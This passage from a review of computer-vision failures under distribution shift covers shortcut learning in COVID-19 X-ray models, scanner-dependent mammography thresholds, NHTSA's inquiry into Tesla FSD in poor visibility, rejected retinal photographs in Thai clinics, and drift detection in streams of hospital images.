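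The researchers built a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain. They report that models trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Models trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues also found the same gap in simpler models, so the size of the network was not responsible. The gap persisted when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling is an unlikely cause.

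They then altered individual images to see what the models relied on. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. This multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million, enough to turn a probability of 1 in 1,000 into 99.9%. It divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect than the markers on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one.

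Posture had a similar effect. The shoulders tended to be higher in the frame in the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700.

These alterations change one feature and leave the patient the same, so they are stronger evidence of a cause than the comparison between hospitals. But they are single examples and don't show the average effect of a marker.

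A shortcut can also work at a new hospital. The researchers found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-rays had passed through the body, in images from both old and new sites. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 at both sites, a model could do well on an external test partly by recognising men.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from detecting signs of the disease. This estimate is uncertain because performance at a new hospital can drop for reasons other than shortcuts. For example, the models may have failed to recognise real signs of disease in images with a different exposure.

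How researchers assemble a collection affects which shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested four COVID-19 collections with networks designed to detect particular shortcuts. Image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in the three that medical professionals curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as markers.

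### Tubes, drains and other clutter

Tubes, implants and surgical instruments can occlude or clutter medical images. Some also reveal what a doctor has already concluded. For example, doctors treat a pneumothorax, in which air collects around the lung, with a drain through the chest wall. Zech and colleagues point out that these drains often appear in NIH images labelled with pneumothorax, so a model may learn to recognise the drain instead of the pneumothorax.

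A model that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax would more often miss untreated patients, who need it most. If 60 of 100 pneumothorax patients in a test set have drains, and the model detects 95% of them but only 50% of the others, its overall sensitivity is 77%. Its sensitivity would be 50% in an emergency department where no patients have been treated yet. A test at another hospital might also give 77% if doctors there insert drains at the same stage. To reveal the problem, researchers would have to report results separately for patients with and without drains.

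The same reasoning applies to skin photographs. If doctors mostly place rulers or draw markings beside moles that worry them, a model can learn to associate the rulers and markings with cancer. Hair over a mole and smoke or blood in a surgical video are closer to ordinary occlusion because they hide the tissue. Researchers could estimate the smoke's effect by comparing video frames just before and just after it appears, since the patient and camera stay the same.

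Poor image quality also occurs in ordinary hospital archives. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on stored images from British hospitals. At the one site where they could analyse the inputs, a small share of images stood out as unusual, mostly because of quality problems that staff could correct. The study did not measure diagnostic accuracy, so it does not show whether these images led to more errors.

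### A model that checks feeding tubes

Some models are trained to check the position of a tube. A nasogastric tube carries food through the nose to the stomach, and feeding a patient through a tube that has entered the lung can be fatal. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* (2023), Drozdov, Dixon and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from Glasgow to recognise whether a tube was in a satisfactory position, in the wrong place or in an airway. On 355 test images, the AUROC was 0.82 for a satisfactory position, 0.77 for the wrong place and 0.98 for an airway.

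The researchers then trained models on restricted groups of images and tested them on images from outside those groups. AUROC fell whenever the test images came from a different maker's equipment, from patients younger or older than the 62-to-76-year-olds in the training set, or from the emergency department.

A statistical test also compared the models' outputs before and after each change. The p-values were below 0.001 for equipment and age, and 0.05 for the department. They reflect how clearly the outputs differed but don't measure how much accuracy the models lost. The three changes may overlap, since an emergency department can have its own machines and younger patients.

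The equipment maker, patient age and department together explained 20% of the variation in the network's internal features. But these factors had little correlation with the tube's position, so Drozdov and colleagues think it unlikely that the model used them as shortcuts. A model can therefore be sensitive to the scanner even when the scanner doesn't help predict the diagnosis.

Unusual anatomy caused many of the errors. All five images that the model wrongly placed in the "airway" class came from patients who had had surgery to pull the stomach up into the chest. Of the 28 satisfactory tubes that it classified as misplaced, 22 lay in a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach has slipped through the diaphragm. A hospital that performs many operations on the oesophagus would probably see more of these errors, even with the same scanners.

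Other tubes seem to have been less of a problem. The model correctly classified 57 X-rays that showed a breathing tube as well as a feeding tube.

### How a new scanner moves the scores

A scanner can cause harm even if the model still ranks patients almost as well as before. Consider ten women, four of whom have breast cancer, and a model that recalls anyone with a score of at least 0.5. A new scanner lowers every score by 0.15:

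| | Scores with cancer | Scores without cancer | Cancers found | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.96 |
| New scanner | 0.75, 0.65, 0.45, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.00 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0.96 |

The AUROC stays the same, but the model misses another cancer at the old threshold.

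Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose to correct this by realigning the scores. For each new score s, they calculate

aligned score = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

F_new(s) is the share of images from the new scanner with a score of s or less, and F_old⁻¹ gives the score at or below which the same share of the old scanner's images fell. In the example, the third-highest new score, 0.45, becomes the third-highest old score, 0.60, and the model detects the cancer again. The method needs only recent scores from the new scanner, not diagnoses.

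The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on British mammograms and set its threshold on images from a Hologic scanner so that sensitivity equalled specificity. They then tested it on three other scanners and measured Youden's index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1:

| Scanner and country | Before realignment | After realignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto, Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens, UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
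| GE Healthcare, UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The improvement on the Hungarian scanner was large. On the two British scanners, realignment largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity but did not increase their sum. The balance still matters because an index of 0.60 can mean that sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, or that sensitivity is 70% and specificity is 90%, in which case the model misses 50% more cancers.

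The AUROC was similar on all the scanners, so it barely reflected these shifts. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes the same pattern outside imaging, in models of acute kidney injury that continued to rank patients well over nine years while their probabilities became less accurate.

The Hungarian result does not prove that the scanner was responsible, because the women also came from another country. Roschewitz and colleagues isolated the cause better by simulating a software update. They sharpened images from the original scanner, and this alone abruptly changed the balance between sensitivity and specificity. Realignment with images from the previous two weeks soon restored the balance. In tests of sample size, 250 recent cases were enough for realignment.

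Realignment assumes that the disease is about as common as before. It makes the new scores follow the old distribution, so the model recalls about the same share of patients however many have the disease. In the example, it would still recall four women out of ten if only one had cancer, and at least three of the recalls would be false alarms. The researchers therefore advise against automatic realignment when the cause of a shift is unknown. Realignment also cannot help if a new scanner makes the model worse at ranking patients, because realigning the scores never changes the patients' order.

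### Tissue slides from new hospitals

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue to make the cells visible, and the colours vary with the laboratory's procedure and slide scanner. Camelyon17 is a public collection of lymph-node slides from five hospitals. Researchers divide the slide images into small patches and label each patch as cancerous or not. Roschewitz and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on 302,436 patches from three of the hospitals and tested it on patches from the other two.

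Half of the patches in every set contained cancer, so prevalence could not explain any change. Youden's index was 0.868 at one new hospital and 0.859 at the other, so sensitivity and specificity averaged about 93%. But at the fixed threshold, sensitivity and specificity had diverged substantially. Realignment narrowed the gap between them and left the index almost unchanged, at 0.864 and 0.863.

The test cannot separate the effect of the stain from that of the scanner or the patients, because all three differ between hospitals. Results for patches also look better than they would for a whole slide. If a healthy slide contained 10,000 patches, a specificity of 93% would produce 700 false alarms.

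### Newer systems still need local thresholds

Commercial mammography systems have the same problem with thresholds as the research models. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, describes a British programme in which 48.3% of women would have been recalled under the vendor's threshold. Local calibration lowered the recall rate to 13.0%. The rate rose again after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment, and the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version.

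In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) compared general and device-specific thresholds for a commercial system on 22,673 Swiss examinations from three devices. The examinations included 130 cancers, an average of about 43 per device. With 43 cancers, a sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a threshold may look best for one device partly by chance.

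A model that does well in a retrospective study still needs local checks. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, with slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). Both sensitivities are low partly because the 39-month follow-up included cancers that appeared after the screening. When the researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it influence care, the data distribution had shifted and they had to recalibrate the threshold.

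Medical foundation models, which learn from large collections of images before being trained for a particular diagnosis, may not depend less on the scanner than other models do. In 2024, Roschewitz and colleagues tested RetFound, a foundation model for retinal photographs, and several smaller networks that had also learned without diagnostic labels. The features of all these networks clearly showed changes in the source of the retinal images, and RetFound did not differ significantly from the others in this respect.

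The features therefore still contain information about the source, and a classifier built on them can use it as a shortcut if the source predicts the diagnosis in the training data. This evidence is indirect because the experiments did not compare the models' diagnostic accuracy at new hospitals.

General-purpose language models can also change even when the hospital's images do not. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, now an old model, took the same radiology examination twice, several months apart, and changed its answer to 25.5% of the questions. Some of the difference may be random variation between runs. A hospital that uses such a model through an outside provider would need to regularly rerun a fixed set of cases to tell a change in the model from a change in the hospital's patients or scanners.

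## Investigations of deployed systems: what went wrong in use

Investigations of deployed systems start from events in ordinary use, such as a crash or a patient leaving a clinic without a result. They can show that a failure had real consequences, whereas retrospective studies use images that somebody managed to take and store, and nobody acts on the model's answers. But investigators usually cannot repeat the event in clear weather or with a different camera, so its cause often remains in dispute.

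### The white trailer in Florida

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a lorry's trailer near Williston, Florida, after the lorry turned left across the road. The car's driver died. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering the car and controlling its speed. Tesla stated some weeks later that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky, and the crash became a well-known example of a vision failure.

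The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, attributed the crash much less to computer vision in its 2017 report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems and a Tractor-Semitrailer Truck*. The board found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way, together with the car driver's inattention, which resulted from relying too much on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

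The board also found that the car's systems did not identify the crossing lorry, and that Tesla had not designed them to. We therefore can't conclude that a darker trailer would have saved the driver. The software may have missed the trailer because of the low contrast, or it may have detected something but not triggered the brakes. The car's radar, which does not depend on a trailer's colour, did not prevent the crash either.

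### Four crashes in glare, fog and dust

A later inquiry by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, concerns crashes in poor visibility involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road at all times. NHTSA opened the inquiry on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes Tesla reported under the Standing General Order. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each car had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused an injury. The first stage of the inquiry, a preliminary evaluation, covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

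The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023 on a highway in Arizona. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), describes the victim as a 71-year-old woman who had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident. Tesla settled her family's lawsuit in June 2026 on undisclosed terms, so the court in that case will not rule on what caused her death.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis. According to Chakraborty's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (2026), the agency must take this step before it can pursue a recall. The closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), lists nine crashes, including one that was fatal and another that injured someone. NHTSA learned of seven from the media or from reports under the order, and of two from Tesla. The engineering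 analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, including 2025 and 2026 models.

### The alleged defect

In 2024, NHTSA alleged that FSD failed to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026, it alleged a failure of degradation detection, the function that should recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. The newer standard is less demanding in one respect, because a system can meet it without seeing through dense fog, as long as it hands control to the driver in time.

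In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD either did not detect the problem or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not state how many of these crashes there were. They cannot include all nine, because one victim was on foot.

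A warning can come too late to prevent a crash. A car travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second) covers 73 metres if its driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, and another 60 metres if it then brakes to a stop at 7 metres per second squared. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle, the driver must therefore be warned at least 133 metres away, or about 4.6 seconds before the car would hit it at that speed. A driver who has been looking elsewhere may need longer.

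Tesla introduced its degradation detection in mid-2021, when it began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even in those three, an earlier alert would have helped only if the driver reacted to it. According to the opening summary of the engineering analysis, NHTSA has concerns about both the original and updated versions of the system. The agency also plans to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

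Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests in a letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It set a deadline of 12 August and warned of civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for an incomplete or late answer. On 5 August Tesla asked for six more weeks for eight of the requests. The agency agreed the next day, as NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records. The table shows some of the most important requests:

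| Information requested | What it could help to establish | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly mileage since July 2024, by driving mode and model | How much driving FSD does | 12 August |
| Time from the first obstruction of the view to recognition, alert and disengagement | Whether drivers get enough warning | 12 August |
| Maximum detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | How much range the sensors lose | 12 August |
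| Correct and false decisions by two updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker" | How often the software overlooks poor visibility | 12 August |
| Speed, software version, alerts and video for each relevant crash | What the system did before the impact | 23 September |
| Changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility | Whether fewer false alarms led to more missed hazards | 23 September |
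| Material behind an internal document called "Radar Saves Us" | What Tesla knew about the limits of cameras alone | 23 September |

The agency considers "Radar Saves Us" particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system and to the changes in degradation detection. Tesla has to supply the related emails, tests and safety assessments. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it doesn't show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

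NHTSA also asked Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 and whether it tested the effect on safety. Tesla had changed the alert's colour from red to yellow and removed its chime. A chime can alert a driver who is not looking at the screen, so removing it could matter most for inattentive drivers, who most need a warning.

NHTSA also requires Tesla to say whether each of 15 public statements is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". These statements matter to the inquiry because NHTSA thinks, from the circumstances of the nine crashes, that the drivers may not have known that FSD's view was impaired or that they had to intervene.

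Krisher reports in *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* that NHTSA emailed Tesla in May 2024, before the inquiry began, to say that the company's public statements conflicted with its owner's manuals and its briefings to the agency. The email became public as an attachment to NHTSA's first set of questions in the case, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024).

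### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Much of Tesla's defence is not public. In December 2024, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response confidential (Tesla, *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024). A later response has no public version because Tesla asked for the whole document to be kept confidential (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025). Outsiders therefore cannot check Tesla's analysis of the three crashes that the update might have affected.

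Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim and for a list of the cars that have the feature. Even if the method works as described, it addresses only glare, and some of the crashes happened in fog or dust.

Tesla also points to its overall safety record. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Tesla's recent figures show one airbag-deployment crash per 5.1 to 5.7 million miles with FSD, against an estimated US average of one comparable crash per 699,000 miles. Teslas driven manually with active safety features had one per 2.1 million miles. FSD therefore had about seven times fewer such crashes per mile than the US average, but 2.4 to 2.7 times fewer than manually driven Teslas. The comparison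 with other Teslas is better because the cars are similar, although drivers may still use FSD on easier roads.

In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) objects to Tesla's comparison of FSD with the US average. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but the national figure counted crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are less severe. The average American car is also older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features. Markey and his co-signatory, Senator Blumenthal, are critics of Tesla, but either difference would make FSD look safer than it is.

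Neither comparison measures how visibility affects crash risk. For example, a system might crash once per 5 million miles in clear weather and once per 500,000 miles in fog, with 1% of its miles in fog. In 100 million miles, it would have 19.8 crashes in clear weather and 2 in fog, or one per 4.6 million miles overall. The overall rate is only slightly worse than the clear-weather rate, even though the risk is ten times as high in fog.

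No recall decision has become public. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash on 13 October 2026, includes a timeline of US action against Tesla whose last entry on this inquiry is the upgrade in March.

### Why crash reports do not give a crash rate

The nine crashes do not show whether FSD is worse or better than a human driver in fog. To calculate a crash rate, NHTSA would need to know how far the cars drove with FSD in poor visibility. In its July letter, the agency asked for mileage by month, driving mode and model, but not by weather, so the reply would allow a rate for all FSD driving but not for driving in fog, glare or dust. A fair comparison would also require the crash rate of human drivers on the same roads in the same conditions.

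Total counts are even harder to interpret. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed* cites a calculation by the news site Electrek that in September 2026 Tesla reported 264 crashes with driver assistance, the highest monthly number in the data. This does not prove that the software had become worse, and some of the reports concern earlier months. One is about a crash on 31 May in which a Model 3 hit an overturned lorry and three people died.

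The number also depends on the definition of a relevant crash. Suppose the system fails in fog, the driver takes over, and the car hits something eight seconds later. Tesla must report this crash under the Standing General Order, which covers crashes where the system was active within 30 seconds before impact. The crash also counts under NHTSA's July letter, which uses a 15-second window. But Tesla's own safety statistics would leave it out, because they include only crashes where FSD was active within five seconds before impact.

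The crash data that Tesla's cars send automatically can also have gaps. Senator Markey's office points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data, and that Tesla withholds details of its reports as confidential business information. The federal data also leave out near misses, even though the vision system may have failed in the same way as in a fatal crash. This could happen if FSD fails to detect a car in fog but the driver brakes in time.

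### Whether the system was active, and whether it was to blame

Drivers can be wrong about what their car was doing. In June 2026 a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that FSD was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the NTSB concluded he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator fully. A database based only on his statement would have recorded the crash as a software failure.

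On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD on. The scene had flares and flashing lights, which can make it harder for cameras to detect objects, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that it failed to detect the patrol car.

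Tesla verified from the car's data that Autopilot or FSD was on when a Model X left the road in Naples, Florida, on 30 September 2026 and a passenger died. UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida* notes that this does not establish that the system caused the crash. To attribute the crash to a vision failure, investigators would need to know what the cameras recorded, what the software detected and decided, and what the driver did. The software version and Tesla's description of the crash might answer part of this, but neither is public.

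The visibility inquiry has better evidence than these single cases because NHTSA has Tesla's internal responses and has found a similar pattern in several crashes. But part of that pattern comes from the agency looking for crashes in poor visibility, so the poor visibility they share is not evidence of a cause. The late or missing alerts and FSD's failure to track vehicles ahead are more informative.

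### Rejected eye photographs in Thailand

A system used in a clinic can also fail by refusing too often to give an answer. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed Google's screening system for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. They visited 11 clinics in Thailand and interviewed the nurses who took the photographs. The system had matched specialists in earlier tests on stored images.

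In the first six months, the clinics submitted 1,838 images, and the system rejected 393 (21%) for low quality. Room lighting was one reason. Pupils widen in the dark, which lets more light reach the retina and makes a better photograph, but only two of the 11 clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. Others screened patients in rooms also used for other work, or where closing the door and switching off the lights was impractical.

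The share of affected patients may have differed from 21%. If every patient had one photograph per eye, the share would have been between 21% (if both photographs always failed together) and 42% (if they never did).

Under the study's rules, patients with a rejected image had to see an eye specialist, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. For some this meant a long journey and a day without pay. Nurses spent time retaking photographs, which tired the patients. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they expected the patients to face unnecessary trouble. The researchers later changed the procedure so that a specialist reviewed the rejected images before anyone had to travel.

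A system that refuses a blurred photograph avoids a guess that could miss the disease, so the rejections were not errors in the usual sense. NHTSA alleges that FSD failed to avoid roughly this kind of guess in fog. But a cautious threshold also burdens patients. The burden is small if a specialist can look at the image within the same week of a refusal, and large if the patient has to travel to a distant hospital.

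Unlike the crash reports, this study has a denominator, so it can give a true rejection rate. It does not show how much of that rate was due to lighting, because the clinics also differed in staff, patients and workload. A test in which the same nurses photographed the same patients with the lights on and off could measure the effect of lighting. The study also relied on observation and interviews, and did not measure whether anyone lost sight because of a delay.

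### Adverse-event reports and recalls of medical AI

*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 safety events involving machine-learning medical devices, drawn from adverse-event reports collected by the FDA. Problems with the data the devices received contributed to 82% of the events, and 16% of the events involved harm. Mistakes in how people used the devices accounted for only 7% of the events but were about four times as likely to lead to harm.

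The 82% figure is evidence that image acquisition matters in practice, but it probably overstates the share of all failures that acquisition problems cause. Staff notice an unusable scan at once. If the software misses a small tumour in a good scan, the error may be discovered a year later or never, and the doctor who then finds the tumour may not know that software had examined the earlier scan.

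*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports 182 recalls among 950 devices that the FDA had authorised. The recalls involved 60 devices (about 6%), and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors. This category would include both a model that fails on a new scanner and a programming fault that affects every image, so we cannot tell from these figures how many recalls image drift caused.

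A recall may also come too late or fail to correct the problem. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars for a software update to address misuse of Autopilot. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because some cars had crashed after receiving it. Digital Trends points out that a high completion rate for such a recall shows only that the cars received the update. Likewise, a hospital that installs a corrected version of medical software still has to check whether the software's error rate has fallen on its own patients.

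## Detecting drift in streams of medical images

A hospital has to compare a model's answers with correct diagnoses to find out whether its error rate has changed, and these diagnoses often arrive late. A biopsy result can take weeks, and a missed cancer may stay hidden for years. Experts could label recent images sooner, but a radiologist who needs two minutes per image would spend 133 hours on 4,000 of them. Software can extract diagnoses from written reports with less labor, although Kore and colleagues warn that drift may make this software less accurate too. Researchers have therefore developed drift detectors that need only the images or the model's outputs.

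### How a drift detector compares two batches

A drift detector tests whether a batch of recent images differs from a reference batch by more than chance would explain. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. **Choose the batches.** The reference batch comes from a period in which the hospital has checked the model's accuracy, and the recent batch from the past days or weeks.
2. **Reduce each image to a short list of numbers.** An X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 brightness values, and a reliable test on all of them would need a huge number of images. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and then reconstruct them, can reduce each X-ray to a few hundred numbers.
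3. **Measure the difference** between the two sets of lists.
4. **Set a threshold** above which the difference triggers an alarm.

A common measure for the third step is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If x and x′ are two different reference images and y and y′ are two different recent ones, then

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y)

Here k measures how similar two images' lists of numbers are. A typical choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by σ. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 among reference images, 0.56 among recent images, and 0.55 between the two groups. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.56 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.06. If both batches came from the same distribution, the three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close to zero.

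The MMD also responds to changes that leave the average image the same. If half of the new X-rays became brighter and the other half darker by the same amount, average brightness would not change, but the images would be less similar to one another and to the old ones.

Even two batches of images from the same month rarely have a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) of exactly zero. A permutation test estimates how large the MMD can be by chance. It mixes the two batches being compared, splits the mixture at random and recalculates the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If the observed MMD is 0.06 and only 20 of the random splits give a value at least that large, the p-value is about 0.02. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the detector raises an alarm.

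A batch test is likely to miss a single unreadable scan, which Guan and colleagues classify as a data anomaly rather than drift. Scoring each image separately is a better way to find such scans.

### Black-box shift detection

The diagnostic model's output probabilities can serve as the short list of numbers. A model that checks for 14 findings gives 14 probabilities per image. In black-box shift detection, the hospital compares these probabilities between the two batches. The hospital does not need the model's weights, so the method also works for commercial products.

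If only the prevalence of a disease has changed (label shift), the outputs can even show by how much, because

share of images flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

If a model with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 18% of images, the implied prevalence is 10%. If it later flags 26%, the prevalence may have risen to 20%, but a new scanner that raises every score could cause the same increase in flagged images.

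Black-box shift detection cannot find changes that don't affect the model's outputs. If a model gives patients with a new disease the same scores as healthy people, its outputs may hardly change even though it misses every case of the disease.

### The arrival of COVID-19 as a test

Kore and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The classifier checked for 14 findings, and they had adapted it to the hospital system using 10,000 X-rays from the first half of 2016. They compared four ways of detecting a change: the classifier's AUROC, an image-based detector that used 512 numbers per X-ray from an autoencoder, black-box shift detection that used the classifier's 14 outputs, and a combined detector that used both sets of numbers. All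 three detectors used the MMD.

To look for drift during the pandemic, the researchers repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between them. The AUROC stayed roughly stable, while the combined detector found the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with a delay. Some delay was inevitable, because the first 30-day periods to overlap with an outbreak still contain mostly ordinary X-rays. Fewer people also came to hospital early in the pandemic, so the researchers sometimes had to lengthen the period to collect 500 images.

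The detector could not identify what had changed. X-rays with the typical signs of COVID-19 became common in March 2020, but patients with other diseases also stayed away. Either change could have set off the alarm.

The stable AUROC offers only limited reassurance. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so the AUROC could not show whether the classifier recognised the new disease. It was also averaged over all the findings, which can hide changes in individual ones. When the researchers changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, the averaged performance measures changed by less than 3%. Scores for individual findings changed more, but they were noisier, and someone would have to monitor many of them.

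### Why some changes are harder to detect

The researchers then created artificial drift by replacing part of a 4,000-image batch with X-rays of one group of patients. They increased the replaced share from 5% to 50% and repeated each step ten times. The combined detector noticed a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% addition of patients aged 65 or over. The last column of this table calculates each group's share of the batch after the addition:

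| Added group | Usual share of patients | Addition needed for detection | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–35 | 6% | 5% | 10.7% |
| Aged 65 or over | 62% | 30% | 73.4% |
| Inpatients | 57% | 30% | 69.9% |

The study design explains only part of the contrast between young and old patients. Most of the patients replaced by extra older ones were already over 65, so a 5% addition would have raised the share of older patients by only 1.9 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for the young. But the design doesn't explain why the detector still needed a rise of about 11 points for older patients. Rarity cannot fully explain the contrast either, because the detector was more sensitive to extra inpatients than to extra outpatients, who make up only 19% of patients. Kore and colleagues could not find the cause.

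They think these differences could cause inequity. A hospital relying on the detector would tend to notice a change among younger patients sooner than an equally large change among older patients, who probably have more X-rays taken.

The output-based detector was nearly as sensitive as the combined one. So a hospital that cannot run an autoencoder on every image may still be able to detect many changes in its patient population from the scores its model already produces.

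### How long detection takes

Larger batches make a test more sensitive but take longer to fill. When the researchers added male patients, a test with 500 images never produced a p-value below 0.1. With 4,000 images, the p-value fell below 0.05 once the addition reached 40%.

A department that takes 100 chest X-rays a day needs 40 days to collect 4,000. If it tests separate batches of that size and a scanner changes halfway through one, the first batch with only new images is complete 60 days after the change. Trillium's archive averages about 131 usable X-rays a day, so each batch would take roughly a month. A small clinic that takes 10 a day would need more than a year.

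The first department would need only five days to collect a batch of 500. That batch size was too small to detect an increase in male patients but large enough to detect COVID-19, so the right size depends on how strongly a change affects the images, which a hospital cannot know in advance. As a compromise, a hospital could run a small test every week to detect large changes and a large test every few months to detect subtle ones, but more tests also produce more false alarms.

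### Whether drift without lost accuracy is a false alarm

When a hospital lacks timely diagnoses, a drift alarm is a reason to pay for labels now and measure the model's accuracy. One might object that the alarm wastes the staff's time if accuracy has not fallen, but Kore and colleagues reply that this assumes the hospital already knows the accuracy.

Even a hospital that labels a sample every month may have an outdated estimate. In an example adapted from the study, 90% of patients are men, and staff check 90 alerts for men and 10 for women. They find 7 false alerts among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% in total, which is below the hospital's limit of 10%. The share of women then rises to 90%. If the staff keep sampling 90 men and 10 women, their estimate will still be 9%, although the true figure is now about 19% (0.1 × 7.8% + 0.9 × 20%). A drift detector could prompt them to change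 the sample.

Errors in automatic labels can likewise hide a real loss of accuracy.

The researchers concede that a hospital with perfect, prompt labels doesn't need drift detection for safety. Detection may still help the hospital find out why performance changed. Their reply therefore justifies checking the model after an alarm, but not switching it off. Checking also takes work, and a hospital that labels 400 images after every harmless seasonal change may soon start to ignore the alarms.

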